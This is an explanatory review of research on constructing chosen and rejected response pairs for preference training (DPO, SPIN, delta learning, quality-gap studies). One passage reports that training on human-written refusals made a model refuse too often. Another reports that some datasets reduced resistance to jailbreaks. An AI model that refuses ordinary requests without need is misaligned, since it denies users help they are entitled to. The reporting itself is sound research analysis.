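Maiya and colleagues found that prompting tends to exaggerate a persona, more in some models than in others. They compared prompted models with fully trained ones, again using GLM 4.5 Air as the judge, to see which gave the more coherent response. The trained version won 89.2% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 93.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 56.5% for Gemma 3 4B. They think the result for Gemma was closer because Gemma exaggerated less when prompted. The judge may have favoured models trained on its own writing.

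A negative prompt does not have to ask for harmful answers. The DLMA paper also tests a pair in which the positive prompt lists ten rules about safety and accuracy, while the negative prompt asks only for helpful, detailed answers. It reports similar effects but gives no figures. Such a negative prompt gives a safety-trained model nothing to refuse, but the gap between the two responses may be small because both prompts ask for a good answer.

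### Answering a slightly different question

A model can also produce a rejected response without being asked for a bad answer, by answering a different instruction. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Mixtral, an open model, first answered a user's instruction normally. It then wrote a closely related instruction with a different meaning and answered that as well as it could. For the original instruction, the first answer became the chosen response and the second became the rejected one.

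The rejected response can be fluent, polite and accurate, so a judge can't identify it by its tone and has to compare it with what the user asked.

The researchers built pairs from 20,582 instructions that called for reasoning. For each pair, they sampled 15 written judgements from the model they were training and kept one whose verdict matched the source label. If none matched, they dropped the pair. This filter removes few wrong labels. Even if the judge agreed with a wrong label only 10% of the time, the pair would have a 79% chance of staying in the data, assuming the judgements were independent.

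They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the judgements they had kept, and repeated the process with the improved judge. After five rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. With human-labelled pairs instead, it rose to 87.0%.

The researchers also compared their method with contrastive prompting. On the same instructions, one round of training raised the judge's score from 75.4% to 83.8% with altered instructions, and to 80.7% when Mixtral was asked to write a bad answer. They did not establish why altered instructions worked better.

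The advantage may not carry over to DPO. A judge reads the rejected response but doesn't learn to write or avoid it, because the training loss covers only the judgement. DPO, by contrast, would lower the probability of a competent answer that is wrong only for this question. The rejected responses would also mostly show one kind of mistake, misreading the request, and would include errors of fact or reasoning only by accident.

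The method offers little control over how much worse the second answer is. A bigger change to the instruction should make the answer less suitable, but the prompt specifies only that the new instruction be related and different. If the change is too small, the second answer may suit the original instruction just as well.

### Prompting only for the good response

Developers can also use a prompt to improve only the chosen response, leaving the rejected one unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, did this for Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. To train the model to refuse unsafe requests with DPO, they compared two sources of chosen responses.

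The researchers first paired refusals written by people with the model's ordinary responses. The human refusals had a very low reference likelihood, meaning the model was very unlikely to produce them. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned. The researchers then used a system prompt to make the model write the refusals itself, and reported that this avoided both problems. They adopted this second version but published no refusal rates for either version.

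The explanation is plausible. In their example, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The human refusal is a general apology that could follow almost any question, while the model's own refusal mentions the specific request. A student trained to prefer the general apology could easily learn to answer harmless questions with it too.

The rejected response is also realistic because it is what the model would normally write. The gap between the two responses depends on how the model already behaves. If it gives dangerous instructions, the gap is large, but if it already refuses, the pair consists of two refusals. Li and colleagues don't describe removing such pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on them caused a sharp fall in refusals.

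Maiya and colleagues also used the student's ordinary answers as rejected responses, but GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen ones in character. After DPO, they tested whether the student kept to its persona in a conversation that began with an ordinary reply from the untrained model. They used a classifier to identify the persona from the student's next reply. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.66 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.84 for Gemma 3 4B. Guessing among the 11 personas would give about 0.09.

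These pairs clearly taught the personas, but different models wrote the two responses in each pair, so students could also pick up GLM's general style. The three students became more alike. With the loving persona, the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to character training, but sharing a teacher may have contributed.

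### Using an earlier version of the student

The remaining methods need no special prompt for either response. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes one called self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a dataset of conversations. They used the dataset's answers as chosen responses and the model's own answers to the same prompts as rejected ones. After each round of training, the improved model wrote the rejected responses for the next round.

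One of their examples shows how realistic these negatives can be. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the model invented exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. The dataset's answer included a disclaimer about not having current figures and described the options in general terms. After one round of training, the model did the same.

The training loss is essentially DPO's, with the model from the previous round as the reference. Chen and colleagues show that if training found the best possible solution, each round would change the model's probabilities as follows:

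$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here p_t is the model at the start of the round, p_data describes how often each answer would appear in the dataset, and λ plays the same role as β in DPO. Training raises the probability of answers that the model gives less often than the dataset does, and lowers the probability of those it gives more often. Once the model matches the data, the fraction equals 1 and training no longer changes the model. The gap between chosen and rejected responses closes as the student improves, and the quality of the dataset limits how good the student can become.

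The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with gains of 2.66 points in the first, 1.32 in the second and about 1 in the last two combined. Further supervised fine-tuning on the dataset raised the average by less than one point. Since the good answers came from the same dataset in both cases, the larger gain seems to have come from contrasting them with the student's own answers.

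SPIN labels answers by source, on the assumption that the dataset's answers are better than the student's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, got much worse results from SPIN with different data. The starting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.73%. It fell to 5.63% after SPIN's first round, then rose to 7.09% after the second. The dataset's answers may not have been good enough to improve this student.

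Their own method addresses a related problem in self-rewarding training, where a model writes several answers, judges them itself, and trains on the best and the worst. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size. The two responses also became more similar in the model's internal representations.

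This weakens DPO even when the pair's weight is still high. The researchers prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the push towards the chosen response and the push away from the rejected one increasingly cancel out as the representations of the two responses converge.

To keep a gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, they used the initial model, from before preference training. In each round, the initial model and the current model wrote seven answers each, and the current model scored all of them. The initial model's lowest-scoring answer became the rejected response, unless the current model had written one that scored even lower. Because the initial model stays fixed, the gap can grow as the current model improves.

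Llama 3.1 8B won 29.44% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with this method, compared with 19.69% with ordinary self-rewarding training that used a similar amount of computation. However, the method also improves the chosen responses by training a temporary, more advanced version of the student to write some of them, so we can't tell from the higher win rate how much the older rejected responses contributed.

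## Trials that pair a weak model with a weaker one

A smaller model can supply worse answers without a negative prompt. It is prompted for a good answer and sometimes fails to give one, so its mistakes should look more like those of the student, the model being trained. In July 2025, Geng and colleagues took both the chosen and the rejected responses from models about as good as the student or worse, and found that the student could still improve.

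### Earlier pairs from stronger and weaker models

Early attempts to rank responses by model size needed heavy filtering. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* reports that its ranking of answers from five versions of LLaMA was often wrong, and that the errors made the reward model unstable. The researchers dropped answers containing phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose chosen response was unusually short. They kept a pair only if a separate reward model agreed with its label.

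After filtering, about 13,000 pairs remained. A reward model trained on them matched 65.2% of human labels in a test of helpfulness. A model trained without the filter for phrases and length matched 55.5%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer (59.4%).

*Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) used DPO with models much further apart in quality. GPT-4's answers were the chosen responses and InstructGPT's were the rejected ones. GPT-4 beat InstructGPT 95.3% of the time on a public leaderboard. After three passes of supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, a student based on LLaMA-7B won 72.8% of comparisons with a baseline model. One pass of DPO raised this to 77.3%. But GPT-4's answers were far better than the student's own, so the result can't show whether DPO needs good chosen responses.

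Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) later found in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* that alignment behaviour in a weak model can transfer to a stronger one and become more pronounced. Geng and colleagues also cite work in which training a model to prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers improved it on some tasks.

### What the hypothesis claims

Geng and colleagues define a utility μ(x, y), which can be any score for a response y to a prompt x that a developer wants to raise. The delta learning hypothesis is that there exist natural preference pairs, with μ(x, y_c) greater than μ(x, y_r), that meet two conditions for a given student:

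1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what the student can already write, so supervised fine-tuning on it harms the student or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair improves the student beyond the utility of the chosen response.

A student that meets the first condition starts at or above the level of the chosen response, so any improvement also meets the second.

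The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. One convincing example would confirm it, and a failed trial with another pair would not refute it. A developer also needs to know how common these pairs are and how much they help.

### Training newer models on older models' answers

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback pairs, filtered using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of competing models. They removed every answer from models rated above 1100, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The highest-rated remaining model, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1091, compared with 1176 for the student Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1103 for a smaller student, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning on the filtered pairs lowered the 8B student's average score by 7.8 points, while DPO raised it by 0.6.

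The smaller student gained slightly more from DPO, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered that average to 54.0. The difference between the two methods was especially large on AlpacaEval 2, where the 8B student's score rose from 24.9 to 26.3 after DPO but fell to 8.9 after supervised fine-tuning.

This experiment still relied on some strong supervision, because GPT-4 had scored the answers in UltraFeedback. Each chosen response was also the highest-scoring of several from different models, so it may have been better than the student's own answer to that prompt, even though none of those models was better than the student overall.

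### Counting bold sections

For a more controlled test, Geng and colleagues defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a response. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write responses with an exact number of bold sections and checked the counts automatically. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and measured how many sections it wrote for new prompts that asked for bold sections without giving a number.

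| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

When the student was trained to prefer three sections to two, it began to write 81 sections, although no training response had more than three. Reversing the labels reduced the count to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal counts had almost no effect, so the direction of the difference within pairs caused the change.

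The result meets both conditions of the hypothesis, but the pairs gave little control over the outcome. A difference of one section produced an increase of 75. In one published example, the number of bold passages rose from 5 to 89, and the student put single words such as "to" and "the" in bold. The text was barely readable, although it did very well on the chosen measure.

DPO can overshoot in this way because its loss compares the probabilities of two fixed texts. Training can strengthen a general tendency to write more sections if that tendency makes the three-section text more likely relative to the two-section one, and the loss doesn't specify three as the right number. How much the student changes depends on the learning rate, the length of training and β. Geng and colleagues chose the learning rate and β using a validation set. If they chose the settings that produced the most sections,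 gentler settings might have produced a much smaller change.

Every pair in this experiment also differed on the same feature and in the same direction. Ordinary answers differ in many ways, and a feature that is more common in the chosen response of one pair may be more common in the rejected response of the next. Runaway growth is a greater risk when one model consistently uses some feature more than the other.

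Supervised fine-tuning was not precise either. After training on responses with nine sections, the student wrote an average of 24.6.

### Preferring its own answers to a smaller model's

The next experiment used real differences in quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts. Geng and colleagues then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. This is the opposite of SPIN, which used answers from the model being trained as the rejected ones.

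| Training of the 8B model | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

Because the student wrote every chosen response, it had no answers better than its own to imitate. Any improvement had to come from the contrast with the 3B model's answers. The experiment therefore directly tests whether a weaker model's answers are useful as negatives.

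The average score rose by only 0.4 points, which could be chance in a single run. The gain is more convincing because scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks and because reversing the labels lowered the average to 0.7 points below the starting model. The largest gain, from 78.2 to 80.0, was on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings using only GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so they did not tune them on the other seven benchmarks.

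One benchmark moved the wrong way. On BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the score fell from 72.7 to 71.4.

The 3B model averaged 57.8, so a gap of about six points between the two models produced a gain of less than half a point. In the bold-section experiment, a tiny difference had produced an enormous change. How much a student changes therefore depends on other factors besides the size of the gap, such as how consistently the pairs differ and how easily the student can exaggerate the difference.

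### Replacing a full preference dataset

The largest trial tested whether a pair of small models could replace an expensive dataset. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built that dataset. For each prompt, the developers sampled answers from four models in a large pool, and for some pairs they included an answer from the model being trained. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen response, and the developers picked the rejected response at random from those with lower averages. This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8B model.

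Geng and colleagues kept the original dataset's prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that had completed supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They replaced the answers and labels, using Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct to write every rejected one. After removing repeated prompts, they had 264,806 pairs. Generating the responses took about 6% of the computation the original dataset had needed. They also built datasets from two other pairs of models.

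| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

These averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best small-model pair matched the Tülu 3 data even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower on average, at 3.98 compared with 4.44.

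The 0.4-point lead is too small to show that the cheaper data was better. It comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where the scores were 36.1 and 32.8. On the other ten benchmarks, both students averaged 66.1. Geng and colleagues also tried several learning rates, values of β and dataset sizes, then trained the best combination with five random seeds and kept the best run. Tülu 3's developers had picked the best of several seeds too. Selecting the best of many runs tends to raise a score slightly even if the runs differ only by chance.

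### How weak the chosen responses were

Qwen 2.5 3B, the model used to make the best dataset, had nearly the same average score as the student but did better on seven of the 11 benchmarks. The table shows some examples.

| Benchmark | Student before DPO | Qwen 2.5 3B | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
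| AlpacaEval 2 (general helpfulness) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 |

About 85% of the student's total gain came on the seven benchmarks where Qwen 2.5 3B was already ahead. On mathematics in particular, many chosen responses were probably better than anything the student would have written, so the main result doesn't cleanly test the hypothesis. But copying better answers can't explain all of the gain, because the student finished well above Qwen 2.5 3B on AlpacaEval 2 and also improved at following precise instructions, where Qwen was worse.

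The least successful dataset provides better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 11.4 points below the student on average and was behind on nine benchmarks. After training on its answers as chosen responses, the student improved on eight of those nine, and its average gain across all nine was 1.7 points. For example, the student's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored only 66.2. The largest gain, however, was 8.7 points on MATH, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B was ahead of the student.

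The Llama pair allows a direct comparison of preference training with imitation on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7, just below the student's 76.0. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a set of slides looking back on the project, reports that supervised fine-tuning on the 3B model's answers lowered the student's score to 70.3, and on the 1B model's answers to 46.4. DPO on pairs of the two models' answers raised the student's score to 81.5.

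### What the pairs contained

Geng and colleagues published examples from the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. In one, the task is to work out how many of 30 cupcakes are left after everyone present in a class gets one. The class has 27 students, three of whom are absent, plus a teacher and an aide. The 3B model correctly answers four, while the 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers six. A stronger model might also make this kind of mistake, which is more realistic than the evasions and insults that negative prompts often produced.

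In other pairs, the main difference is the amount of detail. Asked when humans first settled, the 3B model gives a structured list of regions and dates, while the 1.5B model gives a short, confused paragraph. The list is unreliable too, since it places the first European settlement in Syria, Lebanon and Israel. Both models correctly answer "Yes" to a yes-or-no question, but only the 3B model adds an explanation. Training on such pairs may teach the student to explain more, even when a short answer would do.

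Geng and colleagues found that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and they suspect that this is why the rejected responses were longer on average. For Qwen 3B over 1.5B, chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 776. For Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B, the averages were 777 and 1,318. We can't tell from these averages which response was usually longer, because a few answers that run to the limit can raise an average a great deal.

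### How well model size works as a label

These datasets label the larger model's answer as the better one in every pair. To check the labels, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. It agreed with the label 80.5% of the time.

The rate at which GPT-4o agrees with the size label, which prefers the larger model's answer, has been compared with an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human raters about 65% of the time. This comparison does not show that model size labels pairs more accurately than a judge does. Agreement depends on how different the two answers are, and the 65% estimate comes from other pairs. GPT-4o and the size label could also agree because both favour the same style of answer.

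Training the student on each set of labels was a better test. On the same responses, it averaged 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size labels. GPT-4o had changed a fifth of the labels, but even if those changes were corrections, they brought no overall benefit. Many of the disputed pairs may have been so close in quality that the label hardly mattered.

Scores on individual tests differed more than the averages, in both directions. GPT-4o's labels raised the TruthfulQA score to 62.4, compared with 57.7 for the size labels, but led to a lower score on AlpacaEval 2. That test adjusts scores for length, and the student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favored longer responses when labeling and that the student learned this bias.

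Size is a useful guide to which model is weaker only when the models are otherwise similar. For these datasets, Geng and colleagues paired neighbouring sizes from the same family. Curci and colleagues note that Gemma 2 2B clearly outperforms Qwen 1.5 4B with half as many parameters. When they mixed families, they had to rank the models by benchmark scores rather than size.

### A second student and another training method

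Geng and colleagues repeated the trial with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another model from the Allen Institute. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the model's original preference data, which used about 367,000 prompts. The answers came from a pool of 20 models and from development versions of the student, and GPT-4o judged them. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B to the same prompts. The student's average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with the original data. The Qwen pairs did slightly better on programming but worse on GSM8K (80.6 versus 83.1).

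This trial tested a new student, but much else stayed the same. OLMo 2's developers had followed the Tülu 3 recipe, and Geng and colleagues reused the pair of Qwen models that had worked best in the first trial. The Allen Institute later adopted delta learning for its next models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). In 2026, Curci and colleagues got much weaker results with other students and pairs.

The gains do not depend entirely on DPO. With SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT from 57.2 to 62.4, one point less than DPO did.

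### Effects on safety

The dataset that gave the best general scores also reduced safety the most. In an appendix, Geng and colleagues tested the Tülu students on three benchmarks for refusing unsafe requests and three for resisting jailbreaks. The last two columns show the jailbreak scores of the models that wrote the training responses. A higher score means a safer model.

| Preference data | Student's refusal score | Student's jailbreak resistance | Chosen model's jailbreak resistance | Rejected model's jailbreak resistance |
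|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 71.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 | – | – |

Refusal of plain unsafe requests barely changed, but every dataset weakened resistance to jailbreaks. The drop was largest when responses from Qwen 3B were preferred over those from Qwen 1.5B. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. Preferring responses by model size can therefore work for mathematics but not for safety, since the larger model may not be better at both.

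That explanation doesn't account for the Llama pair. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet the student's resistance still fell by 8.1 points. Geng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the prompts, which all four datasets shared. If few of the prompts are jailbreak attempts, the responses may contain little useful contrast in jailbreak resistance, even when the larger model is safer. They did not test this by changing the prompts.

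## Experiments that vary the size of the quality gap

Geng and colleagues tested how much the size of the quality gap matters by training the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on data from each possible pair of Qwen 2.5 models. The family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 21 pairs. The pair that worked best for them used the 3B model for chosen responses and the 1.5B model for rejected ones.

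### All 21 pairs from one model family

In each pair of models, the larger one wrote the chosen responses and the smaller one wrote the rejected responses to 100,000 of the Tülu 3 prompts. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, and the gap was measured by comparing the two average scores.

The student's average benchmark score rose with the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same pattern. Its gap and that of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs were both above 0.55, which helps explain why the cheaper Qwen pairs worked as well as the Tülu 3 data. The rejected response doesn't have to be terrible, since two small models of neighbouring sizes can produce a large enough gap.

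Three pairs did not fit the pattern. In one, Qwen 1.5B generated the chosen responses and Qwen 0.5B the rejected ones, and the student improved less than expected from the size of the gap. Geng and colleagues suggest that the chosen responses were too weak, because Qwen 1.5B was the only chosen model much worse than the student.

The other two exceptions paired chosen responses from Qwen 72B with rejected responses from Qwen 32B or 14B. These pairings made the student worse than before training, and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. All three Qwen models were much stronger than the student, so the researchers suspect that DPO taught it to avoid good answers. The student improved when they paired the same chosen responses with rejected responses from a model of 7B or smaller.

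The strength of the chosen model mattered less. For each chosen model, the researchers used the dataset that produced the best student. Gains were smallest with Qwen 1.5B and changed little from 3B upwards. This comparison favours the larger models, because the researchers could pick from six datasets for 72B, two for 3B and only one for 1.5B. That makes the levelling off more convincing and the weak result for 1.5B less convincing.

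DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model also improved the student more than supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model. However, the student had already been fine-tuned on answers from people and GPT-4o, so it may have had less to gain from more supervised fine-tuning.

A wide gap between models does not guarantee an improvement. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a sixth of its size, about half of the student models got worse.

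### The average gap and the gap within one pair

*Decomposing the Delta* uses "generator-level gap" for the difference in ability between the two models and "sample-level gap" for the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair.

Choosing two models sets the generator-level gap, and therefore the average sample-level gap, but not the gap in any particular pair. An average of 0.55 could come from pairs that all differ by about half a point, or from many pairs of equal quality and a few with a very large difference. In the Qwen 3B and 1.5B data, GPT-4o disagreed with the size label on about a fifth of the pairs.

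The prompts also affect the gap. *Decomposing the Delta* reports test scores for s1, a family of open reasoning models. On GSM8K, s1-32B solved 94.8% of the problems and s1-3B solved 86.4%, so both must have been right on at least 81%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, they scored 55.0% and 4.8%. At least half of the pairs generated from the AIME problems would therefore contain a correct response from s1-32B and an incorrect one from s1-3B. The same two models would produce mostly small gaps on GSM8K and many large ones on the AIME.

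Contrastive prompting has the same limitation, since stronger prompts can widen the average gap without fixing the gap in each pair.

### Widening the gap in reasoning data

*Decomposing the Delta*, a paper from Capital One, tested whether wider quality gaps help a model that reasons step by step. It used Nemotron-8B as the student and 16,500 mathematics problems.

The first experiment used answers from two weak models, with s1-7B's answers preferred over s1-3B's, and did not check whether any were correct. DPO on these pairs improved the student about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B answers made the student worse.

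The researchers then kept s1-3B as the source of every rejected response and used six models for the chosen ones. Another model, GPT-OSS-120b, rated the reasoning in each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table shows the average difference in rating between the chosen and rejected responses.

| Chosen model | Each step follows from the last | Uses the facts in the problem | Accurate calculation | Sensible overall plan | Little irrelevant text |
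|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B (the student) | 2.01 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 1.77 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.34 |

As the gap widened, the student's mathematics scores changed little, but its science and programming scores rose steadily. The researchers suggest that the student was already too good at mathematics to gain much more from mathematical data. They attribute the science and programming gains to the wider gaps in reasoning quality.

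The experiment can't establish that explanation. Because the rejected model never changed, a wider gap always came with better chosen responses. Nemotron-49B was only slightly better than the student on MATH (94.2% versus 91.2%), but far better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (27.7% versus 12.1%). The student may have improved outside mathematics because it learned from a model that was stronger there, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

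The judged gaps also barely grow in the last three rows. Replacing the student's own responses with Nemotron-49B's widened the gap in step-by-step coherence by only 0.07, although Nemotron-49B is much more capable. Ratings of mathematical reasoning may miss much of what separates strong models.

### Pairs of correct and incorrect answers

The obvious way to create a quality gap in mathematics is to pair a correct chosen answer with an incorrect rejected one. To test how much correctness matters, the Capital One researchers used Nemotron-4B to sample answers to 3,500 problems. They built four datasets, one for each combination of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected answers, and trained Nemotron-8B on each.

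The student's math score started at about 71.1%, and all four datasets raised it, even the one that preferred incorrect answers to correct ones. The score rose most, to 73.0%, when the training data preferred correct answers to incorrect ones, and least, to 71.9%, when both answers were incorrect.

On science questions, the rejected answer seemed to matter more than the chosen one:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science score |
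|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.6 points, so the pattern could be chance.

*Decomposing the Delta* concludes that the student learned mainly from the quality of the reasoning, not from whether the final answer was right. But correct answers usually come from better reasoning. If they did here, preferring incorrect answers reversed the quality gap in most pairs and should have made the student worse, as reversing the labels did in one of Geng and colleagues' experiments. Some of the improvement may have come from something all four datasets shared, such as the style of Nemotron-4B. The researchers also kept the best-performing saved version of the student from each run, which tends to raise every score slightly. Training on pairs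 in which the preferred answer was chosen at random would have shown how large these effects were.

### Training only on the widest gaps

Scoring each pair lets a developer control the sample-level gap directly. The Capital One researchers took the s1-32B and s1-3B pairs and, for each of the five qualities, kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps.

Training on 1,000 pairs raised the student's scores by up to 2 points on easier mathematics, 2.3 on harder mathematics and 0.8 on science. With 5,000 pairs, its score on harder mathematics was within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with all 16,500.

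Selecting pairs by how well each step followed from the last gave the most consistent results. This measure was hard to separate from the quality of the overall plan, since 87% of the top 1,000 pairs were the same for both measures.

The experiment shows that a small dataset can be enough, but it does not show that choosing the pairs with the widest gaps was the reason. Testing that would require a comparison with 1,000 or 5,000 randomly chosen pairs. Geng and colleagues didn't select by gap, but found that training on part of their data was usually slightly better than training on all of it.

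Selection reduces training time, but it also brings back much of the work that source labels avoid. To find the best 1,000 pairs, a developer must first generate all 16,500 and have a judge score both responses in each. The researchers averaged five ratings per response.

### When the rejected response is too bad

Other researchers have found that the quality gap can be too wide. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the student wrote 200 responses to each prompt and a reward model scored them. The researchers picked seven responses from each set: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions and trained four students on each dataset.

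The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.5 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 17.6 |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 43.1 | 33.5 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 19.6 | 48.1 | 34.2 |
| One deviation below | 18.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 | 31.7 |
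| Mean | 17.8 | 17.3 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| One deviation above | 17.6 | 16.1 | 38.1 | 23.3 |
| Two deviations above | 10.6 | 8.0 | 25.9 | 19.8 |

All four student models performed best when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the mean. Using the lowest-scoring response instead reduced performance by 0.7 to 5 points. Too small a gap reduced it far more, and the smallest gap eliminated most of the benefit of training.

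The quality of the responses mattered as well as the size of the gap. In three of the datasets, the chosen and rejected responses were always two standard deviations apart, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 38.8 when the chosen response was of average quality, 43.7 when it was one standard deviation above average and 47.8 when it was two above. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also found that better chosen responses produced better models when the gap stayed the same.

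The lowest-scoring response may harm training for reasons other than the wide gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, as Xiao and colleagues assume, the lowest of 200 falls on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, not much further than the position that worked best. The lowest scores may belong to unusual failures, or to good answers that the reward model scored too low.

Sampling more responses makes these extremes more likely. With the usual pairing of the best and worst responses, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 45.2% with five samples to 42.0% with 400. Pairing the best of 400 with a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate to 49.1%.

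### Why an easy pair might teach little

Xiao and colleagues argue that very wide quality gaps weaken DPO's training signal, because the weight of an easy pair soon shrinks. Their training records offer some support for this. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but did not produce the best student models, which may be a sign of overfitting.

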